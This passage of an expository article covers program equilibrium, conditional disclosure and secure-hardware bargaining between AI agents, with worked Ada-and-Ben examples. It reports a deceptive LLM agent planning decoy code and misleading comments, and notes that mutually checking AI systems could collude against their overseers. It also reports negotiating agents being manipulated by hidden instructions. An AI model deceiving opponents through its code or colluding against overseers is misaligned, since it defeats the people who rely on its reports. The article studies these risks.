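2. L says that if L has a proof, then S is true. Combining this with step 1 gives a proof of S.
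3. If S has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so S is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L has a proof, then S is true. That is exactly what L says, so these steps are a proof of L.
5. Since L has a proof, step 2 gives a proof of S, and both programs cooperate.

Neither program has to reason about the other reasoning about it, and so on without end. The argument also doesn't require the two programs to have the same source code. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, as do some that use different systems of axioms.

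Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what the programs try to prove. Duclaux and colleagues also study the mirror image of this rule, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two such programs both defect, even though each cooperates by default, because Löb's theorem now supplies a proof of defection. When this trusting program meets a suspicious one that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, the trusting program cooperates and gets −1, while the suspicious one defects and gets 3. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, so by symmetry they must take opposite actions. The suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The trusting program is exploited despite having its opponent's full code, because it finds no proof of the defection within its limit.

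FairBot has to search through infinitely many proofs, so nobody could run it. In *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version that checks only proofs up to some length *k* and defects unless one shows that its opponent will cooperate. Using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, they showed that two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since verified this result with Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. Their argument shows that a sufficient *k* exists but doesn't calculate it. They describe the search itself as computationally impractical, and their result comes from the proof rather than from running the programs.

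FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake, because many things that could be modelled as unconditional cooperators, such as a cold virus that doesn't make its host sicker, are not agents at all. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

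PrudentBot's extra check causes problems when proofs have limited length. A proof-searching program defects against an unconditional defector only because its search fails, and it can be harder to prove that a search fails than to carry it out. Barasz and colleagues, who set no limit on length, faced a similar problem and used a slightly stronger set of axioms for the extra check. Duclaux and colleagues' length-limited PrudentBot runs both checks with the same axioms and length limit. Whether two such PrudentBots cooperate depends on an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

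No program does best against every opponent, because anyone can write a program that rewards or punishes others based on their code, for example by punishing only PrudentBot. In bargaining, Ben's program could offer good terms only to programs that concede a lot.

### Simulating the other program

Ada's program could also run Ben's program and see what it does. But if Ben's program does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solves this by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

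Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Ada's program probably simulates Ben's, which probably simulates Ada's, and so on. Each run has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating immediately, so the chain contains 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates, and each run before it copies the one it simulated, so both players cooperate in the real game. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, explains why the chain has to end this way.

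Ben cannot gain by switching. If his program always defects, Ada's program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time and he gets 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 on average, instead of 2. If his program cooperates with probability *q*, he gets 0.15 + 1.85*q*, so he does best by always cooperating. This assumes that his program can't tell a simulation from the real game. If it could, it would cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game.

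Simulation is much simpler than searching for proofs but scales badly to larger groups. With three players, each program would simulate two others, each of which might simulate two more. If ε is below one half, the number of simulations tends to grow, and the process may never end.

The table shows what Ada's program would do against four opponents under each design, assuming the proof-based programs have no limit on proof length.

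| Ada's program | Exact copy | Copy with different wording | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches text | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulates, ε = 0.05 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 95% of the time |

### Any deal above the floor

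In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the natural outcome to aim for. Most bargaining problems have many possible deals, and program equilibrium can support nearly all of them. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) proves this for two-player games. A folk theorem is a result that every feasible outcome giving each player at least some minimum can be an equilibrium. Here the minimum is the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other player can force on you when you respond as well as you can.

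In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minimax payoff is 0, because the worst Ben can do to Ada is defect, and her best response is to defect too. The theorem therefore supports mutual cooperation, but also much less equal outcomes. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, Ben cooperates and Ada defects half the time. Otherwise, defect." Ada then gets 2.5 on average and Ben gets 0.5. Ben would do worse with any other program, because Ada's would defect and leave him with at most 0.

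The same reasoning applies when Ada and Ben divide 100 units. Suppose each program must either name a split or fight. If both name the same split, they carry it out, and otherwise they fight. When neither is armed, a fight gives each of them 35. Each can always force a fight and can do nothing worse to the other, so each has a minimax payoff of 35. Now both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, name 60 for Ada and 40 for Ben. Otherwise, fight." If either submits a different program, they fight, which gives Ben 35 instead of 40 and Ada 35 instead of 60. Neither gains by switching, so 60–40 is an equilibrium.

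This argument works equally well for 60–40, 50–50, 36–64, and every other split in the bargaining range. If only Ada has armed, it works for every split that gives her between 55 and 85. If Ben had some way to harm her beyond winning a fight, her floor would be lower and he could hold her to worse deals. The theorem sets the limits of what she might get but doesn't determine the exact amount.

The theorem even supports outcomes that waste part of the prize. If both programs always fight, neither player can gain by changing, and each gets 35. Programs that fight half the time and otherwise split the prize evenly give each player 42.5, which is also above the floor.

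To support every feasible outcome, the programs sometimes need to randomise together. Each player can include a random 0 or 1 in its program, and the outcome can depend on whether the two numbers match. If Ada picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, nothing Ben picks can change the chance of a match. This solves the problem Powell raised about indivisible objects, because Ada could get the object if the numbers match and Ben if they don't. The loser can't go back on the result, because both programs have already committed to it.

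The theorem doesn't explain how the players settle on one equilibrium. Suppose Ada submits the 60–40 program and Ben submits the same program with 50–50 in place of 60–40. Each program belongs to an equilibrium and each player can read the other's code, but the texts don't match, so the players fight and get 35 each. Proof-based programs have the same problem. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot and PrudentBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems but don't provide a way to solve them. They list this as an open problem, along with how three agents who could read each other's code would divide a prize by majority vote.

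The order in which agents submit their programs could decide the outcome. If Ben reads Ada's program before submitting his own, she can submit one that demands 64 and fights unless he accepts 36. His best response is to accept, since a fight would give him 35. Code transparency then helps whoever commits first, which gives both agents a reason to hurry.

The theorem also assumes that both players know each other's payoffs. If they have private information, they need a way to disclose it as well as to bind themselves.

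### When programs see only part of each other

Under partial transparency, a program has only probabilistic information about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this information doesn't change which outcomes are stable, at least when neither player randomises over programs, if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore still defect. For example, if Ben can only test Ada's program on a fixed set of questions, she can write one that behaves well on those questions and defects elsewhere, so testing helps only if her program can't distinguish a test from a real interaction.

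They then measured how much transparency cooperation needs, using the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above and eight programs, including ones that always cooperate or always defect, several that simulate their opponents, DupocBot, and its trusting mirror image. With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups. In one, the players always cooperated and got 2 each. In another, they both cooperated 11 times out of 18 and got 1.5 each on average. In the third, they always defected.

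To see which of these a population would reach, the researchers simulated evolution from 1,000 random starting mixtures of the eight programs. A program's share of the population grew when it earned more than average. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. When the researchers added two programs that each defect against only one opponent, one of them targeting DupocBot, the figure fell to 97.5 per cent.

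To model partial transparency, the researchers assigned the highest probabilities to programs similar to the real opponent, either in behavior or in code. At transparency level 0, a program learned nothing about its opponent's identity, and at level 1 it learned the identity exactly. Each program cooperated only if it was likely enough to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity for certain. The researchers called this required probability "caution".

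| Caution | Lowest transparency with full cooperation (similar behaviour) | Lowest transparency with full cooperation (similar code) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency level of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level, including full transparency.

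The experiment suggests that agents may not need to read each other perfectly, but the exact thresholds shouldn't carry much weight. Some of the outcomes depend on the same kind of open question about proof length that affects PrudentBot. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, 95.9 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation under full transparency, but the single thresholds under partial transparency disappeared. Cooperation was sometimes possible at a low level of transparency, impossible at a higher one and possible again above that. Players also had to choose from a fixed set of programs, so they couldn't write a new one that resembled a cooperative program and then defected.

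Duclaux and colleagues don't treat cooperation as always desirable. Some safety methods rely on AI systems checking one another, and if those systems cooperate, they could be colluding against the people they work for.

### Language models that write and read strategies

Language models can read and write programs, so researchers can run program games with them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand strategies written as code. Their benchmark, SPARC, uses 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. The model reads a program and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to find the right answer.

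OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6 per cent correct. Since class names such as "Tit for Tat" might reveal the answer, the researchers also tested the models with the comments removed and the class names replaced, and o4-mini scored 88.0 per cent. It still scored 84.2 per cent when they changed nearly all the names in the code to meaningless strings. Weaker models depended heavily on step-by-step reasoning. Mistral Small scored 40.2 per cent when it had to answer at once and 79.7 per cent when it could reason first. All models were less accurate at predicting programs that made random choices. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

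Even the best result means misjudging about one program in eight. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma above, that accuracy might be enough to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose Ada cooperates whenever she judges Ben's program to be cooperative, and she is right 88 per cent of the time. A cooperative program then earns Ben 0.88 × 3 − 1 = 1.64 on average, while one that defects earns him 0.12 × 3 = 0.36. Cooperating is better for Ben as long as she is right more than two-thirds of the time. But this assumes that she judges both kinds of program equally well, and Ben would have reason to make a defecting program harder to judge.

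Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's next experiment gave models that opportunity. Agents running on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote programs to play against each other over ten stages. At each stage after the first, an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage before writing a new one. The programs could also read each other's current code as they played. The agents played two games, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

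Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to mislead their opponent where that would help. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified their strategies. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and rarely tried to exploit it. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. Both they and the purely self-interested agents took moderate advantage of the cooperative ones.

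One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to write code that would mislead a reader. The agent had worked out that its opponent always followed a simple, predictable rule, so it planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this, it planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule but played no part in choosing moves, and a comment describing the program as a slight improvement on that rule. The finished program contained neither. It did keep the uninformative names the agent had chosen to disguise the calculation, but anyone who read the code closely could see the calculation itself. An opponent that could run the program would have learned its behaviour without relying on the names.

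The agents' programs read their opponents' code less than the theory might suggest. They did so most at the first stage, when there was no history to learn from, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and converged on strategies that repeat the opponent's last move. These strategies sustain cooperation through the threat of retaliation in later rounds, which doesn't require reading code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models can reach the kind of program equilibrium that makes cooperation possible in a single round.

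The researchers also tested whether models could improve on Tennenholtz's exact-copy rule by writing programs that cooperate with similar ones. Pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-V3 wrote such programs independently and played 20 rounds. They cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But the instructions suggested cooperating at the start and falling back on a strategy such as copying the opponent's last move, so the agents might have cooperated about as often without comparing their code.

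Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the agents' average scores to simulate which goals would spread through a population. In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested agents took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

Neither Duclaux and colleagues nor Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents divide a surplus. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who can trust each other have little left to bargain over, because mutual cooperation gives them equal payoffs. Ada and Ben would still have to choose between 60–40 and 50–50 even if they trusted each other. Both studies also gave the two sides equal power to hurt each other, and the researchers never made one player stronger to see whether it got a better deal. Agents could do harm by defecting or taking the wrong coin, but they couldn't spend resources to become more dangerous.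 Erdogan and colleagues did have models bargain over a surplus, but those models couldn't read each other's decision procedures or threaten anything worse than walking away.

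## Showing capabilities only under agreed conditions

Code transparency lets Ada and Ben bind themselves to a deal, but the results so far assume that each knows what the other would get from a fight. An agent with hidden strength has to prove it, and the proof may expose something its opponent can exploit. Conditional disclosure is meant to solve this problem by letting an agent reveal information that it cannot fake only if the other agent is bound to use it as agreed. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) showed that private information need not lead agents to fight if they can do this. This is the strongest argument that transparency could end this kind of conflict, but it rests on demanding assumptions.

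### A proof that exposes a weak point

In an example adapted from Slantchev and Tarar (2011), two countries are close to war over a territory. The first offers a split, and the second accepts or fights. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second also has a weak point in one of two places. The first would gain from a sneak attack on the weak point, but it would lose more by attacking the wrong place, so it won't attack without knowing where the weak point is. Inspectors could confirm the army's strength, but they would also find the weak point.

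Suppose Ada has a weak point like this. Ben again makes one final offer, and he thinks there is a 0.25 chance that she has armed. If he attacks the right place, he gains 10 units and she loses 20, whether or not they also fight over the 100. If he attacks the wrong place, he loses 15. He would lose 2.5 units on average from a blind attack, so he doesn't make one.

If an armed Ada lets inspectors in, Ben offers her 55 and then attacks the weak point, which leaves her with 35. If she keeps them out, he offers 35, she refuses, and she can expect 55 from the fight. She would keep them out even if they split the surplus evenly, because she would get 70 and lose 20 to the attack, leaving her with 50. An unarmed Ada has no reason to let them in either. Since Ada refuses inspection whether or not she is armed, Ben learns nothing from her refusal, and the unraveling that would normally expose weak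 agents never starts. They fight a quarter of the time, just as they did when Ada couldn't prove anything.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, shows that war follows when the chance that the second country is strong falls below a threshold, which for Ada and Ben is again 0.4. The problem arises only because Ada must show everything or nothing. If she could prove her strength without revealing the weak point, ordinary disclosure would be enough. DiGiovanni and Clifton think advanced AI agents may often face this all-or-nothing choice. To prove one fact, an agent might have to share its source code or all the parameters of a neural network, and it may be unable to withhold information an opponent could exploit.

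### Devices that choose what to disclose

In the model, each agent has a type, meaning everything it knows privately. Ada's type is whether she has armed and where her weak point is. Types are random, and both agents know their probability distribution. Each agent learns its own type, and then both submit devices at the same time. Each agent's device determines its action and whether to disclose its type to the other agent. Both can depend on the other agent's device. An agent can withhold its type but cannot disclose a false one. The agents also see a shared random signal, which lets them draw lots.

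Now suppose both agents submit devices from the following agreement:

- If the other device belongs to this agreement, disclose my type and do my part. Ada gets 60 if she has armed and 40 if she hasn't, and Ben leaves her weak point alone.
- Otherwise, disclose nothing and hold the other agent down to the lowest payoff I can.

The rule isn't circular, because each device only checks which device the other one is and doesn't have to work out what the other would do.

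Ben's lowest payoff is 30, which he gets on average if Ada refuses every offer and they always fight. Ben can lower Ada's payoff further by fighting and also attacking one of the two places at random. This reduces her payoff by another 10 units on average, to 45 if she is armed and 25 if not.

| Agent | Both keep to the agreement | This agent submits another device |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, armed | 60 | At most 45 |
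| Ada, unarmed | 40 | At most 25 |
| Ben, on average | 55 | At most 30 |

Neither agent gains by switching, so the agreement is an equilibrium and they never fight. All three payoffs are higher than in the ordinary game, where an armed Ada expects 55, an unarmed Ada 35 and Ben 52.5.

The general result is a folk theorem covering every feasible outcome that is "interim individually rational", meaning that no agent does worse than its floor, judged after it learns its own type but before it learns anyone else's. In symbols, agent *j* of type *t* must get *x*(*t*) ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *τ*)], where *τ* is the punishment the other agents use, the maximum is over *j*'s possible responses *a*, and the average is over the others' possible types. The same punishment has to work against every type *j* might have, because the others may not know which one they face.

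The proof has two steps:

1. If everyone keeps to the agreement, everyone discloses, so each agent knows all it needs to carry out the agreed outcome. If one agent deviates, the rest still disclose to each other and can coordinate a punishment, but the deviator learns nothing from them.
2. The deviator then faces *τ* without knowing the others' types. By definition it can get no more than its floor, and the agreement gives it at least that much.

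DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse, that no equilibrium gives any agent less than its floor.

The second step works only because the punishers' information stays hidden. DiGiovanni and Clifton contrast their devices with those of Peters and Szentes (2012), which disclose information no matter what the other side does. If Ada's device did this, Ben could refuse the agreement, learn her weak point and attack it while they fought. This would raise his floor from 30 to 40 and rule out some deals Ada might otherwise get.

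### Why a weak agent can't claim to be strong

Forges (2013) had already proved a folk theorem for agents with private information who can condition their commitments on each other's devices. But her agents cannot verify one another's types, so an agreement must rely on what they report. Her equilibria must therefore be incentive compatible, meaning that no agent gains by misreporting its type. The agreement above is not incentive compatible, because an unarmed Ada would claim to have armed and get 60 instead of 40.

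With verifiable disclosure, an unarmed Ada cannot make this claim. She can only disclose the truth or nothing, and if her device discloses nothing, Ben's device punishes her. DiGiovanni and Clifton can therefore drop the requirement.

Commitment without disclosure could still prevent fights in this example, because Ben could commit to giving Ada 55 whatever her type. But it doesn't always work. In the earlier case, where each agent might have secretly armed with a probability of 0.1, an armed agent expected 53 from a fight, but without disclosure, any rule that prevented every fight could give it only 50 on average. Conditional disclosure solves this by letting the agents reveal whether they have armed, then split 70–30 in favor of the armed agent if only one has, and 50–50 otherwise. This gives an armed agent 68 on average and an unarmed one 48.

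The 2022 version also considers a contest studied by Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, whoever wins. Each firm privately values the prize at between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, even though it could. A firm that values the prize at 80 bids 32, wins 80 per cent of the time and gains 32 on average. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the lower value could bid nothing and the other could make a token bid. The firm with a value of 80 would then gain almost 64 on average. If the firms couldn't verify each other's values, the one with the lower value would exaggerate. The bids are like spending on arms, because both sides pay and only the relative size of the two amounts matters.

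### Simulations that stop together

These devices cooperate only with the exact devices named in their agreement, which makes them as fragile as Tennenholtz's exact-copy program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore built a version that simulates the other agents' programs instead, based on Oesterheld's program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Each program has two modes, one for choosing an action and one for deciding whether to disclose. It usually discloses if the others disclose and keep to the agreement in its simulations.

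Private information makes it harder to end the chain of simulations. Oesterheld's program can stop at any point by cooperating, but Ben's program can't give Ada the agreed share until it has determined whether she has armed. Each program also has to simulate both of the other's decisions, so the number of simulations multiplies at each level.

To solve this, all the programs read from a shared source of random numbers, which supplies one number between 0 and 1 for each level of simulation. If the number for a level is below ε, every program at that level discloses without checking the others. When this happens at two levels in a row, the programs at the first of them have the information they need and carry out the agreement, and the chain of simulations ends. The programs at the levels above see the others cooperate and do the same, up to the real game. No program can tell how deep in the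 chain it is, so none can cheat only in the real game.

The chain is certain to end eventually, but with ε = 0.05 it takes 420 levels on average to get two low numbers in a row. Each simulation can start two more, so the programs couldn't run in practice unless they reused results. The equilibrium is also only approximate, because a player who cheats sometimes benefits when the others disclose and cooperate without checking. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that the gain from cheating is at most *u* × ((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1), where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. Ben could in principle get all 100 units and another 10 from a sneak attack, so *u* is 110 and the limit is about 12 units. Lowering ε to 0.01 cuts the limit to about 2 units but raises the average depth to 10,100 levels.

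### Testing the assumptions

The agents have to submit their devices simultaneously. If Ben could commit first and let Ada read his device, he could offer her 46 if she proves that she has armed and 26 if she proves that she hasn't, and otherwise fight and attack at random. Each type of Ada would get one unit more by accepting, and Ben would get 69 on average. If Ada went first, she could demand 69 whatever her type, and Ben would accept 31 because a fight would give him only 30. They would avoid a fight either way, but whoever committed first would get most of the benefit. Both agents therefore have a reason to hurry, as in the program games, and may end up with incompatible commitments.

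The model also assumes a common prior, meaning that both agents start with the same probabilities. Disagreement about facts they will disclose may do little harm. Suppose both have armed and each is sure the other hasn't. Each expects a 70–30 split in its favour, so both sign up to a deal based on verified strength. They then learn they are equally strong and split 50–50, as the deal requires. Disagreement about what the facts mean is more serious. Suppose Ada thinks her weapons give her a 0.95 chance of winning, and Ben, after inspecting them, puts it at 0.6. She expects 80 from a fight and he expects 25, and no split of 100 gives them both that much. Disclosure can't prevent a fight if their estimates of Ada's chances differ by more than 0.3, unless it also brings those estimates closer together. Fearon suspected that disagreements about strength come largely from misjudging complicated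 situations, and if so, this problem could be common.

Verification has to cover devices as well as types. If an unarmed Ada could fake the proof that she has armed, the limits that Forges found would apply again. Ada also needs to know that Ben will run the device he has shown her. Suppose he might instead use her disclosure to attack the weak point and then fight, which would leave an armed Ada with 35. If the agreed deal gives her 60, she does better to disclose than to fight only if the chance of this is below 0.2. If the deal gives her 70, she can tolerate a chance of up to about 0.43, but if it gives her only 55, she can't tolerate any risk. An agreement that gives the disclosing side a larger share can therefore work with less reliable verification.

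DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency and commitment abilities the theorem requires, and they describe the framework as an ideal standard. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinated.

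The agents must also choose the same equilibrium. In this example, the theorem supports deals that give Ada anywhere from 30 to 70 units on average. Suppose Ada's device implements a deal that gives her 70 if armed and 50 if not, while Ben's gives her 55 and 35. The devices don't match, so each punishes the other. Ada and Ben fight, and Ben attacks one of the two places at random. Together they lose 42.5 units on average, compared with 7.5 in the ordinary game without devices. The simulation version has the same problem, because its programs can be written differently but must still aim for the same deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this and say agents will need to coordinate on a deal or be flexible about which ones they accept.

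Finally, the game is played only once. Ben's device can stop him from attacking the weak point as part of this deal, but in any later dispute he will still know where it is.

### Copies that report back from a sealed box

If Ada shares her source code so that Ben can check her device, he may be able to read her private information in the code before she has agreed to disclose anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could separate the code for their strategy from the code that holds their private information, and so share one without the other.

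They also propose that each agent put a copy of itself in a shared secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies work out what the devices would do and report only those results to the originals. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents. The box doesn't judge the dispute or propose terms, so the agents don't need a mediator.

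For Ada and Ben, the report could be as short as "Ada has armed, and both devices accept 60–40". Ben's copy would see the weak point without revealing it to Ben, so he couldn't exploit it in a later dispute, and Ada wouldn't have to rely on his promise to leave it alone.

Sellers of information face a similar problem, described by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Buyers won't pay for information they haven't seen, but once they've seen it they have no need to pay. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) illustrates this with an American agent who wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. If the buyer could commit to forgetting the list unless they bought it, the seller could let them read it first. People can't make that commitment, but software might be able to. Schlegel and Sun model forgetting as a pill that a player can take in front of the other players. They warn that an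 AI agent might keep hidden copies of what it was supposed to forget, so its promise to forget is credible only if something enforces it.

### Secure hardware for selling inventions

One possible tool is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed proof of which program it is running. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such environments for selling inventions.

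In their model, a seller has an invention whose value only the seller knows. The buyer won't invest without seeing it, but could copy whatever the seller shows and not pay. The seller therefore shows nothing and gets only what the invention is worth without the buyer's investment. If an invention is worth 100 units with the investment and 40 without it, the seller gets 40 and the buyer gets nothing.

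With secure hardware, the sale has four steps:

1. The seller gives the invention to an AI agent inside the secure environment, and the buyer gives another agent a maximum budget.
2. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent.
3. The agents bargain over a price, and either can walk away.
4. If both accept, the buyer receives the invention and the seller receives the money. If not, the environment deletes everything.

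The agents split the surplus evenly, so in the example the price is 70 and each side gains 30 units. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the hardware is secure enough and each agent faithfully serves its owner, the only equilibrium is full disclosure followed by a sale. The seller has no reason to withhold details, because showing more of the invention raises the price and the buyer can't take it without paying.

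Stephenson and colleagues also calculate how valuable a secret the hardware can protect. Several providers each hold part of the key, and *k* of them would have to collude to steal the secret. The colluders share its value if nobody catches them, and each pays a penalty *C* if somebody does. If *d* is the probability of detection, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than *k* × *C* × *d* / (1 − *d*). With five providers, three of whom must collude, the estimates are about 4.4 per cent for *d* and about $7.5 billion for *C*. The scheme could then protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion.

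They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc". The penalty assumes that a detected theft would destroy the provider's entire secure computing business. The estimate of *d* assumes that a group is much easier to catch than its members would be separately. If each provider instead had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being caught, the limit would fall to about $340 million.

The hardware may also fail. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that recover secrets from the timing of a processor's operations or its pattern of memory use. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes TEE.fail, an October 2025 attack in which researchers forged an attestation that passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust. Ada would therefore be unwise to disclose anything inside a machine that Ben controls.

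The result also depends on how well the agents represent their owners. Stephenson and colleagues allow for random errors, such as offering the wrong price, and show that a budget limit and the right to refuse keep the losses from moderate errors small. They don't model an opponent that deliberately manipulates an agent. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that negotiate for users, includes opponents that use deception and hidden instructions. It concludes that reaching an agreement doesn't show that an agent represented its user faithfully. If Ben's agent could trick Ada's into accepting 45 when she has armed, she would lose part of her share even though the box kept her secret.

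### When the secret is a weakness

An inventor wants the buyer to have the invention once the buyer has paid, but Ada never wants Ben to learn about her weak point, whether or not they reach a deal. The box must therefore always delete that information and release only the terms. The version of the scheme in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) comes closer to this, because the owners receive only the final agreement.

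Even the terms can reveal something. Ben can tell from a 60–40 split that Ada has armed, but only once he is bound to the deal. If the deal also depended on how serious her weak point was, he might be able to infer that too. If talks failed only when Ada couldn't prove that she had armed, Ben would conclude from a failure that she was unarmed. The 60–40 agreement avoids this by also including terms for an unarmed Ada.

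Ada could instead prove her strength cryptographically, without showing her weapons to anyone, even inside a box. Stephenson and colleagues object that buyers may not know what to ask. A buyer who wants a forklift might get proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, then find that they have bought an elephant. This problem matters less to Ben, who mainly needs to know Ada's chance of winning. But that chance may depend on details he wouldn't think to ask about, and his agent could look for them if it saw everything.

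The security estimate also applies less well to weaknesses than to inventions. It compares the value of a secret with the business a provider would lose by stealing it. A flaw in a country's defences could be worth far more than $1 billion to an enemy, and a government that could compel the providers to cooperate might not care about their losses. An inventor whose idea leaks may also be able to sue, but Ada might learn of a leak only when Ben attacked, and penalizing the provider would do little to help her by then.

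### How language models respond to proof of security

Working systems are at an early stage. The documentation for *DealProof*, a software project, describes AI agents that negotiate the sale of a dataset inside Intel's secure hardware. The hardware then attests to the agreed price and terms. This description comes from the developer and is not independent evidence that the system is secure.

Bottazzi and Park tested whether models would disclose more when they had evidence that they were in a secure environment. They gave agents running on ten language models an invention to sell and a question about it from a buyer's agent, and varied the information each agent received about its surroundings. Ten inventions and five runs of each case produced 2,000 replies. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the ten models, scored every reply, including its own, from 0 for disclosing nothing to 1 for disclosing everything.

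| What the seller's agent learned | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was not in secure hardware | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| It was in secure hardware, with no proof | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| It was in secure hardware, and the check passed | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| It was in secure hardware, but the check failed | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than when they had only the unproven claim. After a passed check, seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, an unproven claim raised disclosure by 0.14 and proof added only 0.02. If Ada's agent behaved like this, Ben might get it to reveal her weak point just by telling it that the conversation was secure.

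These results don't show that models would fail in a real deployment. To save money and time, the researchers ran the agents outside secure hardware and simulated the check. A test in real hardware would need another way to score the replies, because outsiders couldn't read them. Bottazzi and Park also treat low disclosure as a sign of distrust, although a model might hold back for other reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.25 even after a passed check, which might reflect general caution about trade secrets.

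Bottazzi and Park's earlier test used the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and then move simultaneously. When failed negotiations stayed secret, the models exchanged fewer messages, played more selfishly and formed fewer and weaker alliances, although the researchers had expected more alliances. They suspect that the models didn't recognise that the talks were protected, which led them to study how models respond to evidence of security. Diplomacy is closer to Ada and Ben's situation than selling an invention is, because the secrets are plans that an opponent could use against the player who reveals them.

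## What the capacity to harm is worth once it can be seen

If inspection works, Ada and Ben each know what the other can do and how it will decide. Hidden strength no longer gives them a reason to fight, but they still have to divide 100 units. A visible ability to harm the other agent affects that division even if neither uses it.

### Why only the difference counts

Let *T* be the total to divide, and let *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> be what Ada and Ben would get without a deal. The surplus is *T* − *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>. If they split it evenly, Ada gets her disagreement payoff plus half the surplus:

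Ada's share = *d*<sub>A</sub> + ½(*T* − *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>) = ½(*T* + *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)

This gives the shares found earlier, ½(100 + 35 − 35) = 50 if neither has armed and ½(100 + 55 − 15) = 70 if only Ada has.

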